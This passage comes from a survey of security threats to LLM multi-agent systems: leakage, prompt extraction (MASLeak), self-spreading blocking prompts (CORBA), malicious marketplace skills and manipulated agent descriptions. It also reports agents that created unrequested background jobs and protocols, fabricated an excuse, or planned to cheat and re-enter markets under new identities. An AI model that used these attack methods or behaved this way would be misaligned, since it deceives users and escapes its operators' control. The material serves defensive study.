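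- The coordinator confirms that the company received 3,000 brackets last month.
- The policy checker confirms that it spent €13,200 on them.
- The payment agent confirms that it paid two suppliers for them.

The supplier knows that it delivered 1,000 of the brackets itself, at €5 each. The competitor must have delivered the other 2,000, and its price was

(€13,200 − €5,000) / 2,000 = €4.10

None of the three facts is enough by itself, and no agent saw all three requests at once. Yang and colleagues call this compositional leakage, in which views that are acceptable separately reveal protected information together. Dates and places, which leaked most easily in experiments by Liu and colleagues, may also identify a patient when combined.

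A strict flow rule would have stopped the second answer, because the total depended on the competitor's price. The leak became possible when the company declassified totals without considering what else the recipient knew. The company could more safely record everything each outsider has received and check each new answer against that record, although the record can't include what the supplier has learned elsewhere. The company could also give less precise answers. If it rounded the total to €13,000, the supplier could only conclude that the competitor charges between €3.75 and €4.25.

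### Theft of the system's own design

The system's prompts, tools and structure can also be secrets, since a competitor could use them to build a copy. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) presents MASLeak, an attack that tries to extract them by sending requests to the first agent and reading the last agent's answers. The attacker cannot see anything that happens in between.

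This is harder than stealing a single agent's prompt. The request has to reach the agent in question, that agent has to reveal its instructions, and the revealed text has to survive every later agent until it appears in the final answer. The probability of success is therefore a product:

*P*(success) = *P*(reach) × *P*(reveal) × *P*(survive)

Older prompt-extraction attacks often obtain only the first agent's prompt. MASLeak adapts the self-copying prompt so that each agent passes on both the request and what earlier agents revealed. On 810 synthetic applications, it recovered prompts and task instructions with an average success rate of 87%, and the system's architecture with a success rate of 92% in most cases.

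Yang and colleagues also cite work showing that outsiders can infer a system's communication graph. Knowing the graph would help an attacker find the most influential agent to target.

The flow rule offers little protection here. An agent's instructions shape everything it writes, so labelling them secret would prevent the agent from answering anyone outside. Developers should therefore keep passwords, spending limits and customer data out of the instructions and assume that a determined user may eventually read the rest.

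### When a paraphrase loses its label

The simplest remedy is a need-to-know context, in which ordinary software gives each agent only the fields its task requires. In the example of invoice 118, the mail reader would receive the invoice number and a payment date. It could not reveal the balance under any instructions, because it would never have received that field.

A reference monitor, a component that every message and tool call must pass through, enforces such limits while the system runs. *Maris* (2025) adds one to AG2, a framework for building multi-agent applications. The monitor checks each message separately for each recipient, even when an agent sends it to the whole group. For example, it can deliver the result of a patient query to the agent that contacts patients and withhold it from the epidemiologist agent. It also checks whether the message has the permitted fields.

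Free text is harder to label than fields. If the payment agent writes that "funds are tight until the 30th", it reveals something about the balance without stating it, and software that searches for the number will miss the leak. In a breakdown of 226 leaks by El Yagoubi and colleagues, 184 were paraphrases of this kind. On a separate test set, searching for markers and known formats found only 18% of the leaks. Adding a language model as a judge raised this to 93%, with false alarms on 4.8% of the harmless passages.

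The software can instead assume that everything in an agent's context influenced everything it writes, and label the output based on what the agent has read. Paraphrasing restricted text then doesn't remove its label. But the labels become stricter as the agent reads more restricted documents, and soon it may be unable to send anything to anyone. Starting each task with a fresh, small context keeps this method usable.

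El Yagoubi and colleagues measured how much some of these protections reduce leaks and task success. A filter on outgoing answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% of runs but left internal leaks at 31%. Asking the agents to respect privacy lowered the internal rate only to 29%. In a separate test of 120 scenarios, a prototype that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required agents to share the data it removed. When agents were banned from sharing any sensitive data, they completed only 35 to 65% of tasks in a set of 50 scenarios chosen to study the trade-off between privacy and task success.

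The invoice company could avoid paraphrases by allowing the payment agent to send the mail reader only the code "pay now" or "pay later". Each code reveals at most one bit about the balance, but a series of codes can reveal more. If the code depended only on whether the balance covered the invoice, a supplier that could choose its invoice amounts could use 14 invoices to work out a constant balance of up to €16,000 to the nearest euro, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The company would have to limit the number of codes sent or make the payment date independent of the balance, for instance by paying every invoice after 30 days.

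## Runaway loops and resource exhaustion

An attacker can harm the invoice company by keeping its agents busy, without stealing data or diverting a payment. Every message an agent reads uses computing time and costs money, and agents working through pointless messages are not paying suppliers. OWASP lists this threat as resource overload (T4) and considers agents especially vulnerable because they can queue tasks for themselves, start further processes and involve other agents without a person watching.

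Single agents can waste resources too. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool whose messages keep one agent calling tools for many turns, although the agent's final answer is still correct. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that reported costs per query up to 658 times higher than normal. When several agents interact, work can also continue after each agent has finished its own part.

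### Four kinds of loop

Two agents can get stuck replying to each other. For example, an agent that handles email answers a supplier's agent, which thanks it and asks a polite question, which the email agent then answers. Each reply is added to the conversation history, which an agent rereads before it responds. If each reply adds 200 tokens and nothing shortens the history, the agents write 200,000 tokens over 1,000 replies but read about 100 million.

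Agents can delegate a task in a circle even when each transfer is reasonable by itself. For example, the policy checker can't approve an unclear amount, so it asks the coordinator to have the mail reader confirm it. The mail reader can't determine the amount either and suggests asking the policy checker, which has the purchase order. The coordinator passes the question back to the policy checker, and the cycle repeats.

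*Tasks that spawn tasks.* The coordinator creates a separate task for each line of a long invoice. Each task raises questions about several earlier invoices, which have their own lines.

Retries multiply when several layers of a system each retry a failed task. Suppose a bank's server is slow, and a company's payment agent tries a transfer three times before reporting a failure. If the coordinator gives the order three times, and the program that runs the coordinator starts the whole job three times, the slow server receives up to 27 requests for one transfer. A timeout doesn't show whether the transfer went through, so the company may pay more than once.

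Yang and colleagues treat such waste as a security failure when one attack path reduces the service available to other principals, for example when a loop started by one supplier delays everyone else's payments.

### Limits that start again at zero

Common agent frameworks let developers cap the number of steps or turns. A cap on each agent stops an agent that keeps working on the same task, but if that agent delegates the task, the next agent's count starts at zero. Suppose that for each task, an agent can take ten steps and delegate three new tasks. After five levels of delegation, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 tasks and up to 3,640 steps, without any agent exceeding its limit.

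Limits can also be missing or in the wrong place. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches source code for paths that can repeat costly actions without an effective limit. The tool flagged 74 possible failures in a scan of 6,549 agent projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. In one project, Bisheng, the code kept calling the model as long as the model requested another web search, and every round made the message history longer. The code had an exit command, but it ended only an inner loop.

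That example involves a single agent, and the total of 68 includes loops within agents as well as between them. The share of affected projects, about 0.7%, is also a poor estimate of how common the problem is. The tool detects loops visible in the code's structure, so it would miss two agents that keep exchanging messages without making progress. Hou and colleagues exclude such cases from their study.

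### When follow-ups multiply

A simple calculation shows when a request gets out of hand. Suppose each message causes an average of *m* further messages. The first message leads to *m* others, these lead to *m*² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

This holds only if *m* is below 1; otherwise, the expected total has no upper bound. *m* equals 1 when two agents always answer each other or when a task travels in a circle, and it can exceed 1 when tasks spawn several others.

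The table assumes 5,000 tokens per message and an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens.

| Follow-ups per message | Expected messages | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 25,000 | $0.13 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 100,000 | $0.50 |
| 1.1, stopped after 100 rounds of follow-ups | about 152,000 | about 758 million | about $3,800 |

An attacker who raises *m* from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the resources a request consumes, but the request still ends on its own. If the attacker raises *m* by the same amount again, to 1.1, resource use no longer has a bound.

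Tests can miss a runaway loop because, even when each request causes an average of 1.1 follow-ups, many requests cause none and die out early. If the number of follow-ups has a Poisson distribution, about 82% of initial requests start chains that end by themselves, and the rest start chains that grow without limit. A developer who tries ten requests has a 14% chance of seeing no runaway.

### A blocking instruction that spreads

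Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on attacks against shared resources. They cite only one such study, *CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose name stands for "contagious recursive blocking attacks". The attack uses a self-copying prompt of the kind described earlier. An agent that follows the prompt keeps producing the same useless response and passes the prompt to its neighbours, which then do the same.

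The researchers tested the attack in AutoGen and Camel with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran each configuration ten times and planted the prompt in a randomly chosen agent. They compared the attack with an older injection that tells agents to repeat their last action many times and ask other agents to do the same. The table shows the range across the four models for five topologies.

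| Topology | Agents blocked, CORBA | Agents blocked, older injection | Turns until CORBA's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Ring | 85–98% | 47–57% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Star | 92–98% | 72–82% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Random connections | 67–75% | 32–57% | 5.8–6.3 |

The star topology was the most vulnerable, which is a concern for the invoice system. Once the coordinator is blocked, the other agents have no agent left to work with, even if the instruction never reaches them.

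CORBA's advantage over the older injection was less consistent when agents broadcast their messages to the whole group. With ten agents, CORBA blocked 30 to 79% of them in AutoGen and 36 to 92% in Camel, depending on the model. The older injection blocked 31 to 52% in AutoGen and 39 to 64% in Camel. With five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in AutoGen, the older injection blocked 74% and CORBA only 22%. CORBA peaked within two turns on average in these groups. That average was the same for every model and both frameworks, so it probably reflects the experimental set-up more than the models.

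In a third test, six agents talked freely without a set task, and CORBA blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

Content filters offered little protection because the instruction contained nothing violent or otherwise forbidden. A GPT-4o monitor that read the agents' messages intercepted less than a quarter of the attacks. The text also looked statistically normal when tested with three other models.

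The study is good evidence that blocking can spread, but Zhou and colleagues used old models and measured how many agents stopped working, not how many tokens they used. They also did not test a step limit or a budget, so the results don't show whether such controls would have contained the attack.

### Nine days of conversation

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a long loop. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had access to e-mail, files and the chat service Discord. In one case study, a person who did not own the agents made four attempts to trap them in a loop:

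1. The person asked an agent called Ash to check its files until nothing changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
2. Ash had to monitor a file that its own checks would modify. It started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete.
3. Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.
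4. The person told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

At the illustrative price above, the fourth loop cost about 30 cents, so it is better evidence that a conversation can continue without an end condition than that such conversations are expensive. It also doesn't show that the agents would loop on their own, because they were following an explicit instruction to keep replying.

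The side effects were potentially more serious. During the exchange, the agents designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux scheduled a job that would check for Ash's messages indefinitely. Ending the conversation would not remove that job or the two scripts from the second attempt.

The experiment followed a false alarm. The agents' owner had shut one of them down because they seemed stuck in a loop, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. Operators therefore need a log of what triggered each message to tell a loop from a busy conversation.

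Another case study in *Agents of Chaos* describes a simpler attack, in which a researcher sent an agent more than ten e-mails with attachments of about 10 MB each until the owner's mail server stopped working. This failure is inherited in the sense used earlier, because it requires only one agent with a mailbox.

### Budgets, hop counts and stop conditions

The most direct remedy is one budget for the whole task. If the company allows 200,000 tokens per invoice, the coordinator can give each agent part of that amount, and an agent that delegates has to fund the new task from its own share. Creating more tasks then divides the budget instead of increasing it. In the example with *m* = 1.1, the system would stop after 40 messages and cost $1.

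Chen and colleagues developed the token accounting for a single agent with tools, but it would also work for several agents. A gateway outside the agent handles every call to a model. Before each call, it reserves enough tokens for the complete input and the longest permitted output, and afterwards it returns the unused tokens. Without the reservation, agents working in parallel could together exceed the token budget. For example, if 10,000 tokens remain, two agents could each start a call that may need 8,000, because either call would fit within the budget by itself.

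Their system also fixes the list of subtasks in advance and gives each a budget only once, so an agent cannot get more tokens by restarting, renaming itself or replanning. Total token use can't exceed the limit as long as every call goes through the gateway and nobody has compromised it. Time, tool calls and the size of tool results need separate limits.

A hop count limits how many times a task can be passed between agents. Each task carries a number that ordinary software reduces by one at every transfer, and the software stops passing the task on when the number reaches zero. Internet packets carry a similar counter so that routing errors cannot keep them circulating forever. New tasks have to inherit the remaining count, or an agent could reset it by rewording the task. A hop count stops endless loops, but it doesn't prevent wide branching, which produced 364 tasks in five hops in the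 earlier example.

Software can also detect a cycle by recording which agents have already handled a task. Banning repeat visits would be too strict for the invoice system, where every ordinary invoice returns to the coordinator several times. A better sign of a loop is a repeat visit without progress, such as the same question about the same invoice with no new entry in the company's records. Chen and colleagues similarly look for identical calls, repeated errors and periods in which nothing verifiable changes. A check for repeated text alone could have missed the nine-day conversation, because the agents kept producing new material.

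The decision to stop should not depend on the agents. In another case study in *Agents of Chaos*, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to block incoming messages. For an invoice, the software could stop the agents when the bank's records show a transfer, when the policy checker refuses, or when a deadline passes without either. It should then close the task's channels and remove any background processes and scheduled jobs the task created.

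### When the limit becomes the attack

A strict usage limit prevents an unlimited bill, but an attacker can use it to interrupt the service. OWASP describes an attacker who triggers so many calls to an outside service that the system uses up its quota and legitimate users lose access.

Suppose the invoice company has a daily budget of 10 million tokens. An ordinary invoice uses 25,000, so the budget covers 400 of them. If an attacker can make each invoice use the full 200,000 tokens allowed per task, 50 invoices exhaust the budget and honest suppliers have to wait. Lowering the cap to 50,000 would mean the attacker needed 200 invoices, but it would also cut off complicated genuine ones.

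The company can limit the damage by giving each verified supplier a separate allowance and making all unknown senders share a small one. An attacker with many e-mail addresses could then delay other unknown senders but not established suppliers. Automatically adding computing capacity, which OWASP also recommends, keeps the service running during a flood but makes a runaway loop more expensive unless a total limit stays in place.

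Retries after an interruption need a limit too. Chen and colleagues set aside a fixed recovery budget that nothing can refill, because an attacker could otherwise cause interruptions to obtain more tokens. All interrupted parts of a task share this budget, so repeated attacks on one part could leave nothing for the others. Before retrying an action whose outcome is unknown, their system checks what happened. The invoice company, for example, would look for the transfer in the bank's records before sending it again.

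The limit must also not weaken the company's other controls. In another OWASP scenario, an attacker floods a system with high-priority tasks so that its security agents cannot deal with real threats. If the policy checker runs out of tokens, the payment agent should hold the invoice until someone has checked it. Otherwise an attacker could use up the policy checker's tokens and then send the fraudulent invoice.

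## Malicious agents in open registries and marketplaces

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker had to get text into the invoice system from outside. If the system uses outside agents, the attacker can instead publish one and wait for the coordinator to choose it. Suppose the coordinator searches an open registry for an agent that checks whether a new supplier is a registered company. Several agents do this, and one belongs to a fraudster who plans to send invoices from a company that doesn't exist.

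The fraudster's agent has to get listed, be chosen by the coordinator and pass any checks before it receives work. The fraudster can later change how the agent behaves, and can try to bring it back if someone removes it.

### Getting listed

Anyone can put an A2A agent online without approval. The publisher places the agent card at a standard address on a web domain, where any client can fetch it. A2A doesn't define how clients find these domains, so clients rely on registries or on addresses that a developer or user supplies.

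*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found only 310 valid cards. Two annotators judged 282 harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction telling readers to put the publisher's own agent first when recommending crypto agents.

The annotators read the cards but didn't run the agents, so they would have counted a hostile agent with an honest-looking card as harmless. The probe would also have missed agents listed only in private registries.

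A fraudster can also copy the name and card of an established agent. Models were bad at spotting such copies in the A2A test described earlier, where the attack succeeded about 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack on ANP, another agent protocol, it succeeded 98% of the time. If the ANP test also used ten imitations, the models did worse than random guessing.

### What happened on ClawHub

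The best-documented attacks on an open marketplace involved skills, not agents. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes a typical skill as a folder containing an instruction file and sometimes scripts. The agent loads the instructions into its context and can run the scripts with its own privileges. ClawHub is the main skill marketplace for OpenClaw, the personal-agent program that AgentWorm attacked.

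In *ClawHavoc* (early February 2026), the security company Koi reports checking every skill on ClawHub and finding 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Most had professional-looking documentation that told the user to install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi also counted 29 skills with names resembling ClawHub's. Two skills outside the main campaign appeared to work as advertised but had a back door in the middle of their ordinary code, where a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would miss it.

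*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the campaign took little effort because publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, and ClawHub did not verify account holders' identities. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones.

Other investigators reported different totals. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of the skill ecosystem, includes only cases that its researchers confirmed by hand. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 cites an early estimate by the security company Bitdefender.

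| Investigator | Malicious skills found | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | About 17% | Skills analysed in the platform's first weeks |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 341 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub |
| Antiy, by 5 February 2026 | At least 1,184 | Skills traced to 12 accounts, one of which published 677 |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | 824 | A marketplace of more than 10,700 skills |
| *Technical Report* | 76 | Confirmed by hand in an older copy of ClawHub |

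These totals can't be added because they overlap and come from different snapshots. *Technical Report* also counts the same skill again if it appears under another author or identifier. Koi's two counts suggest that the malicious share fell from about 12% to 8% while the number of malicious skills more than doubled. All the figures count listings, so they don't show how many agents installed the skills.

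Easily created accounts, copied names and faked popularity also work in marketplaces for agents, but the damage would be different. An installed skill can use the host agent's files and logged-in sessions, whereas a remote agent runs on its publisher's server and receives only what the client sends. To steal a password, the remote agent would have to persuade the client to send it or to run something.

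A malicious skill can also compromise a legitimate agent. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, describes two that recast the agent as an independent being with its own goals, and a script that rewrote the agent's prompt. If the invoice company's mail reader installed such a skill, the other three agents would be working with a compromised agent, even though no malicious agent had ever appeared in a registry.

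### How wording sways the choice

Listing the fraudster's agent doesn't guarantee that the coordinator will choose it. If a language model chooses agents by their descriptions, the fraudster can influence the choice by rewriting the agent's description.

Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested how models choose agents, using 106 requests to book flights. GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model read the requests and chose an agent from a list of agent cards. The researchers had added an altered copy of the genuine booking agent's card to the list. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, ran a similar test with tools. They gave a model two tools with the same function and changed the description of one.

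| Type of option | Difference between the options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Positive or negative description | Positive one chosen about 98% of the time |
| Agent | Two descriptions of similar tone | Slightly more positive one chosen 84% of the time |
| Agent | Description repeated three times | Longer one chosen 90% of the time |
| Agent | Name three times as long | Shorter name chosen 97% of the time |
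| Tool | Added sentence praising the tool and urging its use | Correctly used in 78% of cases, against 11% for the original |
| Tool | None, except position in the list | First used correctly in 80% of cases, second in 14% |

The two rows on tools are for GPT-4.1. The 98% figure has little bearing on real markets, because no publisher would write a negative description of its own agent. The 84% figure is more relevant. However, Qiao and colleagues do not describe varying the order of the cards, so position may explain part of their results. Faghih and colleagues tested each pair in both orders to remove this effect.

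Newer models are also vulnerable when descriptions become too similar. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two markets of ten real tools each, one for Amazon data and one for Instagram data. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description every round and was told only to get chosen more often. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol running in their makers' coding agents, chose tools from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 questions in each market.

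All five seller models added claims about data that their tools usually did not return. Buyers still found capable tools with four of the models, but when the sellers ran on the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, they copied each other's wording until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools, and buyers began choosing by list position. The buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where random choice would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

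No seller in this experiment was an attacker, and the products were again tools rather than agents. But when sellers exaggerate, a malicious agent is harder to spot because false claims no longer stand out, and an agent with no real skills can win work through its position in the list. The buyers also didn't see vendor names or usage counts, which might have helped them. A short test on questions with known answers would have exposed the four Amazon tools that couldn't answer any of the 360 questions.

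### Checks before the first task

A company can inspect an agent card before the coordinator reads it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten ways to manipulate a card. Some influence the choice of agent directly, through planted instructions, unsupported performance claims or text aimed at the automated checker. Others misrepresent what the agent does, such as by listing skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The rest use lookalike characters, long irrelevant passages, misleading addresses or missing fields to hide the manipulation.

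The SECCARD checker first confirms that an agent's card has the required fields. Fixed rules then look for suspicious patterns, and a separate language model evaluates the card's meaning. Because that model has no tools or memory, a malicious card can at most make it return a wrong verdict.

With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the model-based check detected 97% of the manipulations inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged one of 60 untouched cards. On the 310 cards from the web, it flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 129 harmless cards, which would make it impractical for automatic admission.

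Even a perfect card checker can't tell whether an agent will behave as its card claims. For that, the company needs a sandboxed trial, in which the agent works on test requests without access to real data or money. The company might ask about 100 businesses whose registration status it already knows. This would expose an agent that can't do the job, but probably not one that rarely lies. If the agent gave a false answer to one request in 200 at random, the chance of missing it would be

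0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

The fraudster's agent could be even harder to catch, because it might answer truthfully about every company except the fraudster's. A trial would reveal the lie only if it included that company.

Monitoring agents' ordinary work after admission can help if the hostile behaviour is frequent. In the A2A test, for example, the agent with undeclared functions lowered the scores on harmless tasks in all three domains, but a single false confirmation in a year would hardly change such a score.

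### Turning hostile in an update

A publisher can also release a harmless product and make it malicious once people depend on it. This happened in 2025 with postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send e-mail. It was a tool rather than an agent, and it used the name of the e-mail service Postmark, which had not published it. After fifteen versions that worked normally, version 1.0.16 began sending a hidden copy of every e-mail to an outside address.

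A company that installs a tool or skill can keep the version it tested and test updates before installing them. This precaution doesn't help if the tested version downloads new code each time it runs. One skill in *MalSkillBench* made every later agent session fetch and run code from the attacker, even if the user never called the skill again.

A company can't keep a remote agent at the version it tested. The A2A protocol hides a remote agent's internals from clients, so the publisher can replace the model and all the software behind it without changing the agent card. Comparing each new card with the last one catches only changes to the description. To catch changes in behaviour, the company can mix test requests with known answers into the agent's ordinary work, so that the publisher can't easily tell which requests are tests.

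### What a verified identity proves

Many proposed defences try to establish who is behind an agent. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) recommends signed agent cards, a trusted registry and a public log of cards. The log would resemble Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates, and would let a company notice when someone issued a card in its name.

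The Agent Name Service, a registry design proposed in 2025, works much like the internet's domain name system. A client would look up an agent's name and receive the agent's address and a certificate that ties the name to a cryptographic key.

| Check | What it proves | How a hostile agent can still pass | State of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed card | The key holder issued this exact card | The attacker signs a false card | Optional in A2A 1.0.0 |
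| Agent Name Service | This name belongs to this key | The attacker registers a new or similar name | A proposal that A2A does not require |
| Publisher verification | A known person or organisation controls the account | That publisher is dishonest, or someone has taken over its account | Not required on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign |
| Public log of cards | Which cards appeared under a name, and when | The card looks honest | A proposal |
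| Sandboxed trial | How the agent behaved on the test requests | It behaves well until the trial ends | Left to each client |

The fraudster could set up a real company, verify it, register a name and sign an accurate card. The agent would then pass every identity check and could still vouch for the fake supplier. An attacker who takes over an established publisher's website could do even more damage, because clients that already trust that publisher may not check the card again.

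Identity is still useful because it prevents the fraudster from posing as a well-known agent and gives investigators a name. It also makes it harder to return after a ban, especially if new identities are difficult to obtain.

### Seventy-three false customers

A registry can rank agents by customer ratings, but in a Sybil attack, an attacker who controls many identities can use them to submit fake ratings.

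Suppose an honest confirmation agent has an average rating of 4.5 out of 5. The fraudster's agent has 12 genuine ratings that average 1.5. If the fraudster adds *n* false five-star ratings, the new average is

(12 × 1.5 + 5*n*) / (12 + *n*)

At *n* = 72 the two agents are tied, and the 73rd false customer puts the fraudster's agent ahead. If accounts are free, the attack costs almost nothing. If a fraudulent invoice brings in €4,200, the fraudster profits unless each identity costs more than about €57.

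The registry could accept ratings only from paying customers, but the fraudster can hire the agent through the false accounts and get most of the money back. If each job costs €20 and the registry keeps 5%, the 73 purchases cost the fraudster only €73 in fees.

Voting has the same weakness. If nine honest agents vote on whether to admit newcomers, an attacker who joins with ten identities has a majority. Five identities are enough to break the Byzantine condition, because a group of 14 can tolerate at most four traitors. Signatures don't help, since each false identity can sign its votes with its own valid key. Yang and colleagues add that systems whose agents create other agents also need rules for how much trust the new ones inherit. Otherwise an attacker could use one trusted agent to create many more.

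The registry can count votes and ratings per verified organisation instead of per account, which helps only if organisations are expensive to create. It can also give more weight to customers with long records, although a patient attacker could build these in advance.

### Removal and return

Suppose the company reports the false confirmation and the registry removes the agent. Clients that saved the agent's address can still send it work unless they check for revocations. If the coordinator downloads the list of revoked agents once a day, the agent can keep receiving tasks for up to 24 hours after its removal. Client software should check for revocation before sending each task to an agent whose answers can trigger a payment.

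Once the listing is gone, the company still has to cancel any credentials it gave the agent, close open tasks, and find every entry in the case file that relies on the agent's answers. Yang and colleagues note that the design of shared state determines whether anyone can later trace and repair information derived from a bad source. If the case file says only "supplier confirmed", nobody can tell which confirmations to repeat. Removing a skill from a marketplace also doesn't delete installed copies, so Koi offers a scanner that checks the skills an agent already has. Such a scanner finds only skills that someone has already identified as malicious.

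The publisher can then return under another name, as *Technical Report* observed with malicious skills on ClawHub. Agents that run businesses might adopt the same strategy without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which buyers could judge sellers only by reputation, and probed the language-model sellers for signs that they intended to exploit this. It detected an intention to start again under a new identity in 63.4% of cases. In every case, it detected an intention to cheat near the end of trading, when a bad rating would no longer matter. These results measure signs of intent in a simulation, not actual fraud.

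A registry can discourage removed publishers from returning by requiring a deposit that they lose if their agent commits fraud. If the deposit is €1,000, clients might trust the agent with decisions worth up to a few hundred euros. But a fraudulent invoice for €4,200 would still bring in more than the publisher loses, and so would many small frauds committed before anyone noticed the first.

The invoice company can rely less on the agent's honesty by asking for an answer it can check. If the agent has to return the supplier's registration number, ordinary software can look up that number in the official company register and compare the name and address before the coordinator continues. The agent still saves work by finding the right register and entry, but a supplier that isn't in the register will fail the check even if the agent vouches for it.

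## Adversarial counterpart agents in transactions between organisations

An honest agent from another organisation can also cost the invoice company money. Suppose the company adds a buying agent to order equipment, and a supplier responds with its own sales agent. The supplier and its agent are both genuine, but the agent has instructions to get a high price, so it is working correctly when it gets one.

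An agent that works against its owner inside one company is compromised or faulty, but in a transaction between two companies, a price of €5,000 instead of €4,500 is a loss for the buyer and a success for the seller. What counts as harm therefore depends on which party the threat model protects. Yang and colleagues argue that a threat model must name this party as well as the protected property.

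Persuasion is also legitimate. The buying agent needs the sales agent's messages to learn about stock, delivery times and alternatives, so it can't ignore them. Treating these messages as information rather than instructions helps against planted commands, but the sales agent still chooses which information to give.

Finally, no operator sees both sides of the transaction. The company can log everything its own agent reads and writes, but it can't inspect the instructions of the supplier's sales agent or what that agent told other customers. It also can't isolate or repair that agent, as it could with one of its own.

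### Where bargaining ends and an attack begins

In hard bargaining, the sales agent opens with a high price, refuses discounts or sets a deadline that the supplier means to keep. In deception, it makes a false claim, for instance that the supplier has discontinued a cheaper model. In prompt injection, its message contains a planted instruction, such as an order to ignore other suppliers. Hard bargaining calls for a better negotiator, deception for a check of the facts, and prompt injection for controls that keep outside text from directing the company's agent.

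What counts as an attack is disputed. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) treats a factual claim in a product description as an attack if it steers a shopping agent to a more expensive product. One of the paper's test sentences stated that the more expensive product met or exceeded the cheaper one on every specification the customer had asked for. That could be true of many products, and a human salesperson could say it without anyone calling it an attack. The paper focuses on the effect, which is that one sentence from the seller changes what the customer's agent buys.

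The researchers reported their findings to the vendor of the payment protocol they tested. The vendor accepted one finding, a leak of payment details caused by an injected instruction, as a moderate-severity bug. Its review of the factual claims was still open when they published.

A sales agent can also deceive without its owner wanting it to. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trading experiment among employees, an agent apologised for a late reply with the made-up excuse that it had been busy moving house. If an agent made up a delivery date in the same way, it would mislead the buyer as much as a deliberate lie would.

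### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market to study such encounters. Assistant agents represented customers, and service agents represented restaurants or building contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses.

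Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If the average price was $20, a customer who paid $18 gained $22 if the purchase met every requirement, but lost $18 if it lacked the required parking.

The researchers then let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards, invented satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injection, either a plain instruction to choose the business or a fake emergency notice telling agents to avoid its rivals. The emergency notice combined an injection with false statements, so its results don't show which of the two caused any effect.

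Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation attempt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also did well, although Gemini had some trouble with the emergency notice. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often redirected all payments to the manipulative business. False awards and invented customers also worked on the two smaller models.

Every model, including those that resisted manipulation, strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60 to 100% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the weakest bias in the contractor market, but still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. A supplier could exploit this bias by answering quickly, without any false statement or hidden instruction that a filter could detect. The invoice company could counter it by having ordinary software hold all proposals until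 a deadline and then present them together in random order.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because unsuitable businesses fill the agent's context and some of them make the early offers that the agent tends to accept.

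### Agents of unequal strength

Abdelnabi and colleagues studied negotiation among language-model agents in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024). In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined what happens in ordinary sales when one side has a better model. A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated over real products, from electronics to houses, for up to 30 rounds. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget.

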